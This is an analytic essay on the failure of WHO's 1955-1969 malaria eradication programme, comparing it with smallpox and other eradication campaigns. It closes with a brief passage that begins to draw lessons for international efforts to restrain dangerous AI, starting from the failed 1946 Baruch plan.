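The Malaria Special Account paid for much of WHO's own work in the programme's early years. Litsios (2008), in *The third ten years of the World Health Organization*, an official history, dates the steep fall in the account's funds to 1965. The United States had stopped contributing two years earlier, so earlier payments may have lasted until then. WHO then had to meet the programme's running costs from its regular budget, which all member states fund through their dues. The Assembly began to examine the programme more closely, while family planning and smallpox eradication were becoming higher priorities.

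In 1967 the delegates asked for a re-examination of the whole strategy. More and more areas were going back to spraying every house, and Nájera and colleagues report that progress slowed particularly after 1966. During the two-year review, the reviewers also tried to measure how malaria, and getting rid of it, had affected national economies, but they lacked reliable data. WHO therefore could not show what economic return eradication had produced, although its promoters had presented it as a good investment fourteen years earlier.

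On 24 July 1969, the World Health Assembly resolved that where eradication did not yet seem feasible, governments should control malaria with the means they had, as "a necessary and valid step towards the ultimate goal of eradication". It also called the basic health services "crucial" to eradication. Both statements reversed earlier thinking. UNICEF's regional director had dismissed control as primitive in 1955, and WHO had recommended malaria services largely independent of the rest of the health system.

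Accounts differ on whether this ended the attempt at eradication. Thellier and colleagues write that WHO officially abandoned it in 1969, while *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a comparison with smallpox, says that WHO never did. The wording of the resolution supports the second view, but WHO acted more as if it had abandoned eradication. It released most of the programme's advisory staff, according to Smith and colleagues. In October 1970 its Expert Committee reserved eradication for places that could finish within a predetermined time. Everywhere else, governments were to reduce illness and death as far as their resources and local conditions allowed.

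This compromise worked badly. In 1975 WHO's secretariat told a committee of the executive board that the organisation had been unable to carry out the 1969 strategy. It blamed a general unwillingness to admit even partial failure and break with the past, and concluded that "it was probably a mistake to stipulate that 'global eradication' remained the objective". That explanation probably gives too much weight to psychology, since malaria services were also losing money and professional staff in those years. But a government that still officially aimed at eradication had a reason to keep its old spraying organisation, even when a different one would have controlled malaria better.

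### Fifty successes and forty-nine failures

The best overall count comes from a list of 131 national elimination attempts that Richard Feachem and others compiled. The list covers more than the programme, though most of the successes date from the programme's years. Smith and colleagues set aside 32 attempts still under way and compared the remaining 99.

| | 50 successful attempts | 49 failed attempts |
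|---|---|---|
| Countries with a later resurgence | 4 (8%) | 36 (73%) |
| Average income per person, in 2005 dollars | $7,598 | $2,069 |
| Doctors per 1,000 people | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Share of people carrying parasites around 1900 | 20% | 33% |

The four successes that later had a resurgence were Armenia, Mauritius, South Korea and a group of former Soviet republics. Two of them have since got rid of malaria again.

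The table shows that the programme failed at its stated goal but left dozens of countries permanently better off. Fred Soper's teaching that eradicating a species ends in either "glorious success or dismal failure" therefore did not hold for malaria. A country that eliminated malaria could usually stop most of its spraying and stay free of the disease, even though the worldwide campaign had collapsed. Eliminating smallpox, by contrast, saved a country little money until the last case in the world, because it had to keep vaccinating everyone until then.

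According to Nájera and colleagues, the countries on WHO's official register of successes were not highly malarious as a whole, although some contained small areas with a great deal of malaria. Keusch and colleagues credit the programme with considerable success in 25 countries, but describe most of them as relatively rich or as islands. An even split between success and failure is therefore a poor guide to the chances of poor countries in central Africa, few of which made a national attempt.

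### Why malaria stayed away

Macdonald's theory predicted that elimination would be fragile, because R0 should return to its old level once spraying stops.

Smith and colleagues checked this against records from 30 countries that had eliminated malaria. The countries recorded 249,250 cases brought in by travellers and only 4,993 caught locally. Each case, imported or local, therefore caused about 0.02 new ones on average. R0 must have been above 1 when malaria was established there, so transmission had fallen at least 50-fold. The true fall may be larger, because health services often miss imported cases. A few large outbreaks also account for much of the local transmission, and most countries had almost none in most years.

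The successful countries were richer, had more doctors and had less malaria from the start, as the table shows, which may explain their success. But once Smith and colleagues accounted for whether a country had achieved elimination, none of these three factors significantly predicted a resurgence. Fourteen countries kept malaria out despite being poorer than South Korea, the poorest of the four that failed to. This is only weak evidence against the importance of wealth, because a statistical test can't show much with only four failures, and income was close to being a significant predictor.

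Elimination may also change how people respond to an infection. Adults in a malarious village have some immunity, so many carry parasites without feeling ill and never see a doctor. After some years without malaria, this immunity fades, and most people who become infected develop a fever. With *falciparum* malaria, the fever starts around the tenth day, while the forms of the parasite that infect mosquitoes need about twelve days to mature. A patient who quickly gets effective treatment will therefore infect few mosquitoes.

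Suppose an untreated person can infect mosquitoes for 200 days and a treated one for five, and that R0 without treatment is 5. If three in ten infected people get treatment, the average person is infectious for about 141 days and each case causes 3.5 new ones, so malaria persists. After elimination, 19 in 20 infected people might get treatment. The average then falls to 15 days and each case causes about 0.4 new ones, so malaria brought in by a traveller dies out. The same district can therefore sustain malaria or stay free of it, with no change in its mosquitoes, depending on whether malaria was recently eliminated there.

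A country should therefore keep spraying until immunity has faded, which may be some time after the last parasite has gone. The result also depends heavily on clinics, because if only eight in ten people get treatment, each case causes 1.1 new ones and malaria can return. It also holds only up to a certain R0. In the example village from earlier sections, where R0 is 30, each case would cause about 2.2 new ones even if 19 in 20 people were treated.

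Losing immunity makes malaria more dangerous to adults, as seems to have happened in Zanzibar after 1968, but it also makes infections easier to notice and treat. Which effect matters more depends on whether a clinic with effective drugs is nearby.

Smith and colleagues also consider changes in the mosquitoes. In South Africa, DDT removed *Anopheles funestus* from much of its range, and the species stayed rare for a time after the country switched to pyrethroids. Then pyrethroid-resistant *funestus* arrived and malaria rose again, though drug resistance may have contributed. In parts of Europe where malaria had disappeared, an earlier researcher found that the local mosquitoes fed on cattle rather than people. This can't be the general explanation, because several countries without malaria still have mosquitoes capable of transmitting it, and Greece has had recent outbreaks.

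Finally, travellers may rarely bring the parasite to places where it spreads easily, because most of them go to cities, where few malaria mosquitoes breed. Smith and colleagues compared maps of transmission and travel time in countries that still have malaria. In more than half of these countries, transmission potential was over 100 times higher in places at least four hours from a large town than in the towns. If the same holds where malaria has gone, the low figure of 0.02 mainly describes cities, and some remote districts could still have an explosive epidemic if an infected person arrived.

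Ceylon's last parasites were in and around the jungle, close to the mosquitoes that could spread them. This may help explain why six local cases in 1963 were so much more dangerous to Ceylon than hundreds of imported cases are to many countries today.

Smith and colleagues think that the explanations overlap and that their importance varies by country. The effect of treatment matters most for policy, because it would mean that elimination partly sustains itself. But their evidence for this effect is a deliberately simple model, and some countries have never relied on the effect. Nájera and colleagues point out that relatively rich islands with many tourists keep malaria out through continuous, expensive mosquito control. Smith and colleagues also doubt that elimination would last in the most malarious parts of Africa without enormous continuing investment.

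### Seventy-five resurgences

Cohen and colleagues asked why malaria came back elsewhere. In August 2011 they searched the medical literature in English, French and Spanish for places where malaria had risen for more than one season after control measures had reduced it. They found 75 such resurgences in 61 countries, described in 208 reports. Two reviewers then sorted every cause suggested in the reports. Most resurgences had several suggested causes, so the figures in the table overlap.

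| Suggested cause | Resurgences, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| **Weakened malaria control** | **68 (91%)** |
| Lack of money or supplies | 37 or 39 |
| Complacency, poor management or poor execution | 32 |
| War or disaster that disrupted the work | 17 |
| A deliberate halt | 17 |
| Lack of cooperation from the population | 7 |
| **Greater potential for transmission** | **44 (59%)** |
| Movement of people or mosquitoes | 32 |
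| New farms, dams, roads or other development | 19 |
| Weather or climate | 11 |
| War that displaced people or destroyed homes | 8 |
| Growing poverty | 5 |
| **Technical problems, mainly resistance** | **24 (32%)** |
| Resistance to drugs | 15 |
| Resistance to insecticides | 14 |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that malaria usually returned because people stopped using methods that still worked. In Turkey, one of their examples, mosquitoes were highly resistant to insecticides in the 1970s, but those who studied the resurgence blamed poor operations caused by administrative and financial problems.

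The three main categories are harder to separate than the table suggests. In Nicaragua, mosquitoes had become resistant to both DDT and dieldrin by 1960, and malaria returned to its original level. Other insecticides existed but cost more, and the country was short of money, so a writer could reasonably blame either funding or insecticides. In Costa Rica, development both raised the potential for transmission and weakened control. Banana companies moved workers from malarious areas into districts where mosquitoes bred well, and the malaria service protected fewer of those workers.

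The evidence behind the table is also thin. Of the 273 causes that the reviewers recorded, only 45, or 16 percent, were backed by substantial analysis. The order is the same among those 45, since 27 concern weakened control, 15 concern greater transmission and three concern technical problems such as resistance. But 45 claims about such different places can't support precise percentages. The number of resurgences linked to funding is also uncertain, because the abstract gives 39 and the main text 37, though the difference is too small to affect the ranking.

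The dates are a bigger problem for explaining the programme's failure. According to the starting years listed by Cohen and colleagues, only 17 of the 75 resurgences began between 1955 and 1969, and one of those was in China, which was outside WHO. Three began earlier and 55 began later. Some of the 23 that started in the 1970s were probably delayed effects of the programme's collapse, but the wars that followed the break-up of the Soviet Union cannot explain decisions made in Geneva in the 1960s.

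Each resurgence also counts once, whatever its size, so the one in a few Nigerian villages after the Garki project has the same weight as the one in India, where reported cases reached six million.

The review's result depends most on how it defines a resurgence. Malaria can only come back where somebody has first pushed it down, so the review leaves out places where the methods never worked well enough. If mosquitoes in southern Mexico avoided sprayed walls from the beginning and malaria continued, there was no resurgence to study. Biological obstacles would be most common in such places. The review is therefore good evidence about why countries lost their gains, but poor evidence about why others never came close to elimination. The same limit applies to *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman, 2012), which concluded from the review that the greatest threats were "not biological,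 but financial". Newman worked in WHO's malaria programme, and the article also appealed for donations to the Global Fund.

### Would steady money have been enough?

Countries in much of Asia could probably have held on to what they had gained. India ran short of DDT while it still partly worked. Indonesia had resistant mosquitoes and resistant parasites, but it greatly reduced malaria again when its malaria service intensified its work after the resurgence. Taiwan depended on foreign money and received it for long enough to eradicate malaria. Newman adds that Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam have substantially reduced malaria since the early 1990s by increasing and sustaining prevention and making drugs widely available.

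Poverty alone did not rule out success either. According to Cohen and colleagues, the countries trying to eliminate malaria around 2012 had almost the same average income per person as those that had eliminated it in the 1960s and kept it out.

But in several Asian countries, money alone would not have been enough. Afghanistan received Soviet funds in the early 1970s, but cases rose from fewer than 20,000 in 1970 to 127,000 in 1976 because its malaria service, already working badly, could not cope with DDT resistance. In Bangladesh, the war of 1971 uprooted millions of people and destroyed their homes. Within a few years, reported cases had tripled from their pre-war level of under 100,000. More money would not have let teams spray houses that had been destroyed. Ceylon withdrew its spray teams because it had met WHO's conditions for doing so. It would have needed a better rule for stopping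 as well as the money to continue.

Steadier funding would also have given resistance more time to develop, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that resistance could become more important where malaria services keep going for longer. If Asian countries had sprayed DDT without interruption through the 1970s, more of them would probably have needed the expensive replacements.

In some parts of tropical Africa, at the edges of the malarious zone and on some islands, steady work might well have been enough. An eradication campaign in Madagascar had reduced malaria to a few pockets by 1960. The country then let its protection lapse, and by 1979 it had closed even the centres that gave out preventive drugs and treatment. Malaria in the highlands rose rapidly until DDT spraying brought it back under control. Mauritius eliminated malaria, then stopped regular testing and cut back mosquito control, and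 the disease returned after a natural disaster in the 1970s.

Money would not have brought elimination in places like Garki, where transmission continued despite spraying and repeated drug treatment of the whole population. It could have paid for permanent control, but only if donors had kept funding it indefinitely. The results at Pare-Taveta suggest that such control would have saved very many children.

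Some governments could have paid more of the cost. Newman reports a calculation that 75 of the 99 countries that then had malaria could buy a bed net for every person at risk with one percent of government spending. The other 24 could not, and nets are only one part of malaria control.

### How the causes rank

The worldwide goal failed because of tropical Africa. Malaria would have continued there even if every country elsewhere had eliminated it, because no method that researchers tested in the region during the programme or soon afterwards stopped transmission over a large area. Even with full funding and no resistance to DDT, the programme would still have failed at Garki. None of the other causes alone would have made eradication fail everywhere.

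Most of the countries that came close to eliminating malaria and then lost their gains did so because they reduced their efforts too soon. The most common reason was lack of money, followed closely by poor management. Weak surveillance should be listed with them, although Cohen and colleagues don't count it separately, because a country needed good surveillance to stop spraying safely and to notice in time when malaria returned.

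Resistance ranks below these causes. It was a serious obstacle in some countries and raised costs in many more, but some countries with resistant mosquitoes eliminated malaria, and DDT was still useful in several that failed to. This ranking may somewhat understate the role of biology, because the best count covers only resurgences and because mosquitoes that merely avoided sprayed walls were easy to miss.

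The reliance on a single method is hard to place in such a list, because writers explaining an outbreak in one district mention the missing DDT or the unpaid spraymen but seldom add that the national plan contained no alternative. Yet this reliance made the other problems worse, because a malaria service that ran short of DDT had no other method to use. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS*, a comparison of disease programmes, attributes the oversimplified and standardised plan to the campaign's humanitarian appeal and the urgency it created. If this is right, the promoters' most effective argument for acting at once also made the programme more likely to fail. However, this is an interpretation that no count of cases could confirm.

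### Primary health care and new research

Malaria continued to worsen in South Asia after the Assembly's decision. Reported cases in the Indian subcontinent rose from nearly 2 million in 1972 to 6.5 million in 1976, including large epidemics in countries that had seemed close to elimination in the 1960s. Economic policy also made malaria worse elsewhere. During the crisis of the 1970s, Brazil and Indonesia encouraged farmers and miners to settle in their forests. Nearly a million people moved into the Brazilian Amazon in that decade, many of them without immunity. Nájera and colleagues describe massive outbreaks in such areas and a brisk trade in all kinds of malaria drugs, which helped drug resistance spread.

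WHO meanwhile changed its approach to health. Halfdan Mahler, who succeeded Candau as director-general in 1973, wanted to bring basic care to everyone instead of fighting diseases one at a time. One model was China, which had trained farm workers as "barefoot doctors" to give first aid, vaccinations and simple treatment in their own villages. In 1978 an international conference at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, made primary health care the centre of the movement for "Health for All by the Year 2000".

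Malaria work became part of these general services. In principle this filled the gap that had caused surveillance to fail in so many countries, since a village health worker could test and treat people with fever all year round. But Keusch and colleagues write that malaria lost visibility and funding, and that the HIV epidemic overshadowed it in the 1980s. WHO's 1972 plans had still called for malaria specialists in each ministry, with trained teams below them to map breeding places, spray houses and examine blood, but many countries were losing these specialists and teams.

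Research did better. In 1975 WHO, the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme launched a joint research programme on tropical diseases (TDR). Its malaria work covered drugs, immunity, the biology of the parasite and field studies. Scientists had just learned to grow *falciparum* parasites continuously in the laboratory, which made it much easier to test drugs and look for a vaccine. WHO's list of research questions shows how much the eradication programme had left unanswered. For example, researchers still did not know why some *Anopheles* mosquitoes transmit malaria efficiently and others hardly at all.

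### Eradication since 2007

For about three decades, few people in international health proposed eradicating malaria. Funding recovered before calls for eradication resumed. Newman reports that international commitments rose from under $100 million in 2003 to more than $2 billion in 2011, and that malaria death rates fell by about a quarter worldwide over the decade. Bill and Melinda Gates called for eradication in 2007, and a year later the Roll Back Malaria Partnership, an alliance of governments, donors and UN agencies, made it the official long-term goal.

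This time countries decide for themselves whether to attempt elimination, rather than following a single plan with a date for ending malaria. WHO advises them to study first whether elimination is feasible. Zanzibar made the first such study in 2009 and found that success would depend mainly on how many infected people arrived from elsewhere. Smith and colleagues argue that a gradual approach is sensible because elimination is stable. Each country that succeeds sends fewer infected travellers to its neighbours, so malaria can shrink region by region without all countries finishing together. They also propose an international team to help with large outbreaks, as insurance.

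The Assembly adopted WHO's present strategy, which runs to 2030, in 2015. Its four targets, as listed in Down To Earth's *Accelerate efforts to end malaria*, are to cut case rates and death rates by at least 90 percent each, eliminate malaria in at least 35 countries, and prevent its return where it has gone. In 2020, an advisory group that WHO had set up in 2016 supported the goal of a malaria-free world. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* finds broad agreement on eradication as a vision, but disagreement about whether the world can achieve it in the foreseeable future, and therefore about when to start another campaign with a deadline.

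Malaria elimination has advanced much faster than the reduction of illness and death. TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says* reports that WHO has certified 47 countries as malaria-free, including Egypt in 2024 and Georgia, Suriname and Timor-Leste in 2025. The number of countries with malaria fell from 108 in 2000 to 80 in 2024, and The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026) reports that 37 countries have fewer than 1,000 cases a year. But malaria still killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, about 95 percent of them in WHO's African region. If the trend that WHO reported in 2024 continues, the world will miss its 2030 targets by 89 percent for cases and 88 percent for deaths.

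The programme left behind roughly the same division that exists today. Countries with moderate transmission and working health services are eliminating malaria, while the places with the most malaria are not close to doing so. Health ministers and donors therefore still have to choose between eliminating malaria in countries with few cases and saving more lives in countries with many. The choice becomes harder as budgets shrink, and allAfrica's *World Malaria Day* reports that at least 21 countries have cancelled or reduced important malaria work, including surveillance.

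In April 2026 WHO nevertheless declared that ending malaria "in our lifetime is a real possibility". WHO has better grounds for optimism than the planners of 1955 in one respect, because it no longer depends on one tool. By that month 25 countries were introducing vaccines, and Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Aufruf* (2026) cites first reports from Kenya, Malawi, Ghana and Cameroon of clearly fewer severe cases and hospital admissions. In 2024, 54 million children received preventive drugs during the malaria season, compared with 200,000 in 2012. But some of the tools WHO mentions, such as genetically modified mosquitoes and long-acting injections, are still in development. Nobody has yet shown that any combination of these tools can end transmission across a large area with an R0 like Garki's.

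The Philippines, which tried in the 1950s to spray every house in its malarious areas, now works to eliminate malaria province by province. In November 2026 its health department declared Camarines Norte and Sulu free of malaria. It also launched a plan to eliminate the disease nationwide by 2030 and keep it from returning, with particular attention to the island province of Palawan. Daily Tribune's *DOH targets malaria-free Philippines by 2030* (2026) gives about 3,900 cases up to October, compared with more than 9,000 in all of 2024.

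## Why failed campaigns belong in the comparison

In 1980, soon after WHO declared smallpox eradicated, experts met in Washington to discuss which disease should come next. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who had led the smallpox campaign, recalls in *Eradication* (1998) that their suggestions included leprosy, rabies in towns and gum disease. He told the meeting that no other disease was suitable, and he was not invited to the later meetings.

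WHO's member states voted for both the smallpox and malaria campaigns. Both campaigns had strong leadership and an inexpensive main tool, which for smallpox was a vaccine that cost one or two cents a dose. Someone who studied only smallpox might conclude that these advantages were enough to eradicate a disease, because they would not see that the malaria programme had them too and still failed.

### Selecting on the outcome

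Researchers sometimes choose cases because they succeeded and then look for what those cases have in common. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome, or on the "dependent variable". Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains that such researchers collect only half the information they need. Two fast-growing countries may share a feature that slow-growing countries also have, and researchers can't find this out by studying only the fast-growing ones.

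Geddes's main example is Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies had grown quickly. Researchers noticed that all five governments tightly controlled workers, and many concluded that suppressing unions helps a poor country grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for a ban on unions or severe violence against workers. She compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Across seven East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the differences in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7 percent, and the more repressive countries, if anything, grew slightly more slowly.

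Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept much of this warning but object to how Geddes applied it. She had also used nine Latin American countries to test Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help cause revolutions, but Skocpol had limited her theory to agrarian states that had never been colonies. Anyone who adds cases to a comparison must show that the same causes could be at work in them.

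Collier and Mahoney also see some use in studying successes alone. If even one success lacked a feature, that feature can't be necessary. To show that a feature isn't sufficient, researchers need a campaign that had it and still failed.

A feature that doesn't guarantee an outcome may still make it more likely. Geddes found eight cases in which one of nine Latin American countries lost a war and either lost territory or was invaded. Only one led to a revolution within twenty years, and two other revolutions happened without such a defeat. But nine countries over about 160 years of independence give roughly 70 twenty-year periods. Revolutions happened in two of the 60 or so periods without a defeat, or about 3 percent, compared with one in eight after a defeat. These numbers are far too small to prove Skocpol right, but they aren't evidence against her either.

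### Eight campaigns

Smallpox was the fifth disease that people tried to eradicate. The four earlier attempts, against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria, all failed (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*).

| Disease | Campaign | Main tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookworm, an intestinal worm | 1909 to the 1920s | Drugs and latrines | Failed; still common in poor countries |
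| Yellow fever | 1915 to the late 1920s | Removing places where the town mosquito breeds | Failed; forest animals carry the virus |
| Yaws, a bacterial infection mainly of children | About 1955 to 1970 | One injection of long-acting penicillin | Failed; WHO is trying again |
| Malaria | 1955 to 1969 | DDT on house walls | Failed worldwide; many countries eliminated it |
| Smallpox | 1959 to 1977, with a new plan from 1967 | Vaccine | Eradicated |
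| Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle | 1994 to 2011 | Vaccine | Eradicated |
| Guinea worm | Since the 1980s | Water filters, and keeping infected people and dogs out of the water | 10 human cases in 2025 |
| Polio | Since 1988 | Vaccine, mostly by mouth | More than 99 percent fewer cases, but not eradicated |

The yaws campaign is the least known of these, although it was large. Health workers examined about 160 million people in 46 countries and treated 50 million. They looked for people with symptoms, and for the first ten years nobody systematically tracked the disease. When researchers later tested blood samples, they found far more infected people without symptoms than expected. Henderson says this made eradication "quite impossible", and that research could have revealed the problem much earlier.

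Guinea worm is close to eradication without a vaccine or a drug to cure it. People catch it by drinking water containing tiny water fleas that carry the larvae. Ten to fourteen months later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister. If the patient cools the blister in a pond, the worm releases larvae into the water. According to CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate*, about 3.5 million people in 21 countries had the disease when Carter's charity, the Carter Center, began leading the campaign. Volunteers taught their neighbours to filter water through cloth and to report new cases, often for a reward of $100 or more. In 2025 health workers investigated more than a million rumours of the disease, most of them within a day.

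The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports 10 human cases of Guinea worm in 2025, the latest full year and the lowest count ever. Animals are now the main obstacle, and infected dogs can contaminate a pond just as people can. The national figures in El Nuevo Día's *El mundo se acerca a la erradicación del gusano de Guinea humano* (2026) add up to 683 infected animals in 2025, a slight rise, including 445 in Cameroon and 147 in Chad. Mediafax's *Boala viermelui de Guineea, aproape eradicată* reports that every country must go three years without human or animal infections before the world can declare the disease eradicated. That can't happen before 2029, even if the last infection occurs in 2026.

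Polio has been close to eradication for longer. Undark's *The Enduring Appeal (and Folly) of Disease Eradication* (2018) reports more than 350,000 cases in 125 countries in 1988 and 22 in 2017, all in Pakistan and Afghanistan. But the campaign has repeatedly missed its deadlines and was still unfinished in 2026. CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reports polio in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. The campaign has to deal with both the wild virus and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine, which can also cause outbreaks.

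### Malaria and smallpox side by side

The World Health Assembly's overwhelming vote in 1955 gave the malaria programme a stronger mandate than the smallpox campaign ever had. In 1959 the Assembly approved smallpox eradication by acclamation but provided little money. In 1966 it debated a proper budget for three days and passed it with 60 votes, two more than required.

The malaria programme also had far more money and staff than the smallpox campaign. Henderson says it took more than a third of WHO's spending over 15 years, and that its WHO staff of about 500 was far larger than any other programme's. Henderson and Klepac give a lower share, at least a fifth of WHO's funds during the 1960s. WHO budgeted $2.4 million a year for smallpox, and cash donations for it came to only $79,500 in the first seven years. The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million in total, according to Healio's *Pivotal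 strategies in smallpox eradication* (2013), roughly an eighth of Henderson and Klepac's figure for malaria.

Malaria eradication had a global mandate, a cheap tool and strong leaders in Soper, Russell and Candau. It still failed, so these advantages can't be sufficient, even together. They may still be necessary, because the successful smallpox campaign had all three. Collier and Mahoney's objection also applies here, because these advantages might be enough against a virus with a good vaccine but not against a parasite that mosquitoes carry. In that case, the difference between the diseases is part of the explanation.

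Three differences seem especially important.

| Disease | Lasting vaccine | Cases easy to see | Spreads without insects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Eradicated |
| Guinea worm | No | Yes, once the worm emerges | Yes | Nearly eradicated |
| Polio | Yes | No, few patients become paralysed | Yes | Unfinished |
| Yaws | No | Often not | Yes | Failed |
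| Hookworm | No | Often not | Yes | Failed |
| Malaria | No | Often not | No | Failed |
| Yellow fever | Not until the 1930s | Often not | No | Failed |

The smallpox vaccine gave lasting protection, so interruptions were less dangerous than in malaria campaigns. If births add 4 percent to a population each year, a year without vaccination leaves about 4 percent of people newly unprotected, while a year without respraying walls with DDT leaves almost everyone unprotected. The vaccine also needed only one dose and stayed effective for more than a month at 37°C.

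Smallpox surveillance was much easier because patients had a distinctive rash. In Indonesia, a health worker could go to a school, show the children a picture of a child with smallpox, and ask who had seen anyone like that. Children aged eight to twelve usually knew of any cases within about ten kilometres. This method could not have found people who carried malaria parasites without feeling ill.

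Smallpox also spread directly from person to person, so workers who found a patient could often stop the outbreak by vaccinating the people nearby. Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from house to house, so a patient can infect people he has never met.

### How little eight cases can prove

The table supports a few modest conclusions. If the Guinea worm campaign succeeds, then eradication doesn't require a vaccine. Polio shows that even a good vaccine doesn't guarantee quick success. The absence of insects isn't enough for success either, since the hookworm and yaws campaigns failed without having to fight any. Of these factors, easily visible cases match the outcomes best, because smallpox, rinderpest and Guinea worm had them and none of the four failures did.

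Such a good fit could easily be a coincidence. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether each of the six finished campaigns had some feature. The tosses have a 1 in 64 chance of matching the two successes and four failures perfectly. If a researcher considers 20 such features, the chance that at least one matches perfectly by luck is about 27 percent.

Several real features also perfectly distinguish the successes from the failures. Both successful campaigns had a lasting vaccine, and none of the four failures started with one. All four failures also began before either success, so perhaps people got better at eradicating diseases. Six cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

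Anyone who fills in such a table also knows which campaigns failed. In 1955 a doctor would probably have called yaws easy to see, because it causes sores on the skin. The table's entry for yaws, "often not", is based on blood tests that researchers did only after the campaign had run for ten years.

Chance may also have mattered within the smallpox campaign. Henderson writes that it succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins", and that odd circumstances or extraordinary work by field staff often decided the result. Henderson and Klepac report that the campaign's leaders weren't confident of success until 1975, two years before the last case. If the civil war in Ethiopia had gone differently, the same vaccine and plan might have failed. Studying smallpox as a success can therefore make its methods look more reliable than they were.

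### What the smallpox planners changed

The people who ran the smallpox campaign studied malaria's failure closely. According to Henderson, the malaria programme had three operating rules that they reversed.

The malaria programme was independent of the health services, and each country's malaria chief reported directly to the head of government. Malaria staff usually earned somewhat more than other health workers, so the programme attracted some of the best people, which weakened the ordinary services. The smallpox campaign worked through those services. Its staff found that most countries had plenty of underused health workers, and that most of them did well once someone gave them direction. Teachers, religious leaders and village elders also helped.

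The second rule was uniformity. A manual prescribed identical job descriptions for every country and even specified which charts should hang on office walls. The smallpox planners set broad goals and let each country choose how to reach them.

India's smallpox campaign shows why the freedom to adapt mattered. Reports of cases passed through several levels of offices, where officials sometimes changed them, so news of an outbreak often arrived too late to contain it. The campaign responded by periodically sending 130,000 health workers to search every village, and later every house, within ten days. The first searches found dozens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search.

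The malaria programme's third rule was that research was unnecessary. Senior WHO officials thought the same about smallpox and told the team that it needed only better management. The team did research anyway and found that the vaccine protected people for much longer than textbooks said, which made repeat vaccinations less important. Studies also showed that the virus did not persist in animals, so smallpox would not return from the forest as yellow fever had.

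Some of this research was quality control. In 1967 perhaps 80 percent or more of the smallpox campaign's vaccine was seriously substandard. With help from Dutch and Canadian laboratories, the campaign tested the vaccine independently and taught producers to improve it. By 1973 all of it met the required standards. A new forked needle used a quarter of the usual dose, and people could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

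Nájera and colleagues note that the smallpox campaign investigated all outbreaks and clusters of cases before it tried to investigate every individual case. This put scarce staff where the disease was spreading fastest. They recommend the same order for malaria elimination, with individual cases investigated only once few remain.

It is uncertain how much these changes contributed to success. Henderson was judging his own campaign, and Nájera and colleagues rely partly on his account. Henderson also admits that an independent smallpox service would have been politically unacceptable and unaffordable, so the campaign used ordinary clinics partly because it had no choice. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with good vaccine before they could organise teams to find and contain outbreaks. In those countries at least, the vaccine seems to have mattered more than the search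 for cases.

### Learning too much from failure

Studying only failures is the opposite mistake, and people make it too. By the late 1960s, many health experts had concluded from the malaria programme that no disease could be eradicated. Candau, who had urged governments in 1955 to eradicate malaria, shared this view by 1966. UNICEF, which had helped pay for malaria eradication, refused to contribute to another eradication campaign.

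Smallpox caused about 50 million new cases a year in the early 1950s, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. If three more delegates had withheld their votes in 1966, the budget to eradicate it would have failed. Henderson and Klepac also say that the support of 18 West African countries had made approval certain, so the budget may have been at less risk than the vote count suggests. But the delegates who judged smallpox eradication by the malaria campaign were wrong.

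A deadline, a worldwide goal and direction from above were not enough to make a campaign fail. The smallpox campaign succeeded with a ten-year target and a worldwide goal, and in 1980 other health planners condemned it as authoritarian and "top-down". Someone who studied only malaria might also blame these features for the malaria programme's failure.

Henderson draws a stricter lesson from the failures. Neither the yaws nor the malaria campaign began with large pilot projects in the most difficult areas, and he believes such pilots would have kept both campaigns from starting. He may be right about malaria in tropical Africa, but a discouraging pilot there would have been a poor reason not to attempt elimination in Taiwan or southern Europe. Pilots are more useful for deciding where to aim for elimination than for making a single decision about the whole world. The smallpox campaign might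 not have met Henderson's standard either, since he described its ten-year plan as initially "little more than a theoretical hope".

Dozens of countries permanently eliminated malaria, so the programme was not a total failure. Nájera and colleagues also credit it with seriously trying to use local maps and with an important influence on how later health programmes were planned. The yaws campaign failed too, but it treated 50 million people, and WHO now hopes to eradicate yaws by 2030.

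The malaria programme is one failure in a list of eight when counted as a single worldwide campaign, but more can be learned by counting its national campaigns separately. They include many successes and failures against the same disease, mostly with the same method. Smith and colleagues compared 99 of these national attempts. Their comparison is far more informative about malaria than any comparison with smallpox, and it is possible only because so many countries took part in a programme that missed its goal.

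## What the case can tell efforts to stop dangerous AI

The smallpox planners could study a failed campaign run by their own organisation. People who want to stop companies from building or releasing dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) have no such campaign to study, so they borrow examples from other fields. Many cite nuclear weapons, and some cite smallpox eradication or the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

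### The precedents that AI writers use

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines a negotiation that failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed international control of atomic weapons and the technology behind them. The Soviet Union responded with a rival plan a few days later, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

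Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from this. Some are encouraging, such as that a proposal which normally looks naive can become official policy in a crisis. Others are less encouraging, such as that support may be cynical and that governments tend to muddle through with poor information. Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about generalizing from one case, since a single large shock could have changed the result, so they advise readers to learn mainly from how people reasoned and made decisions.

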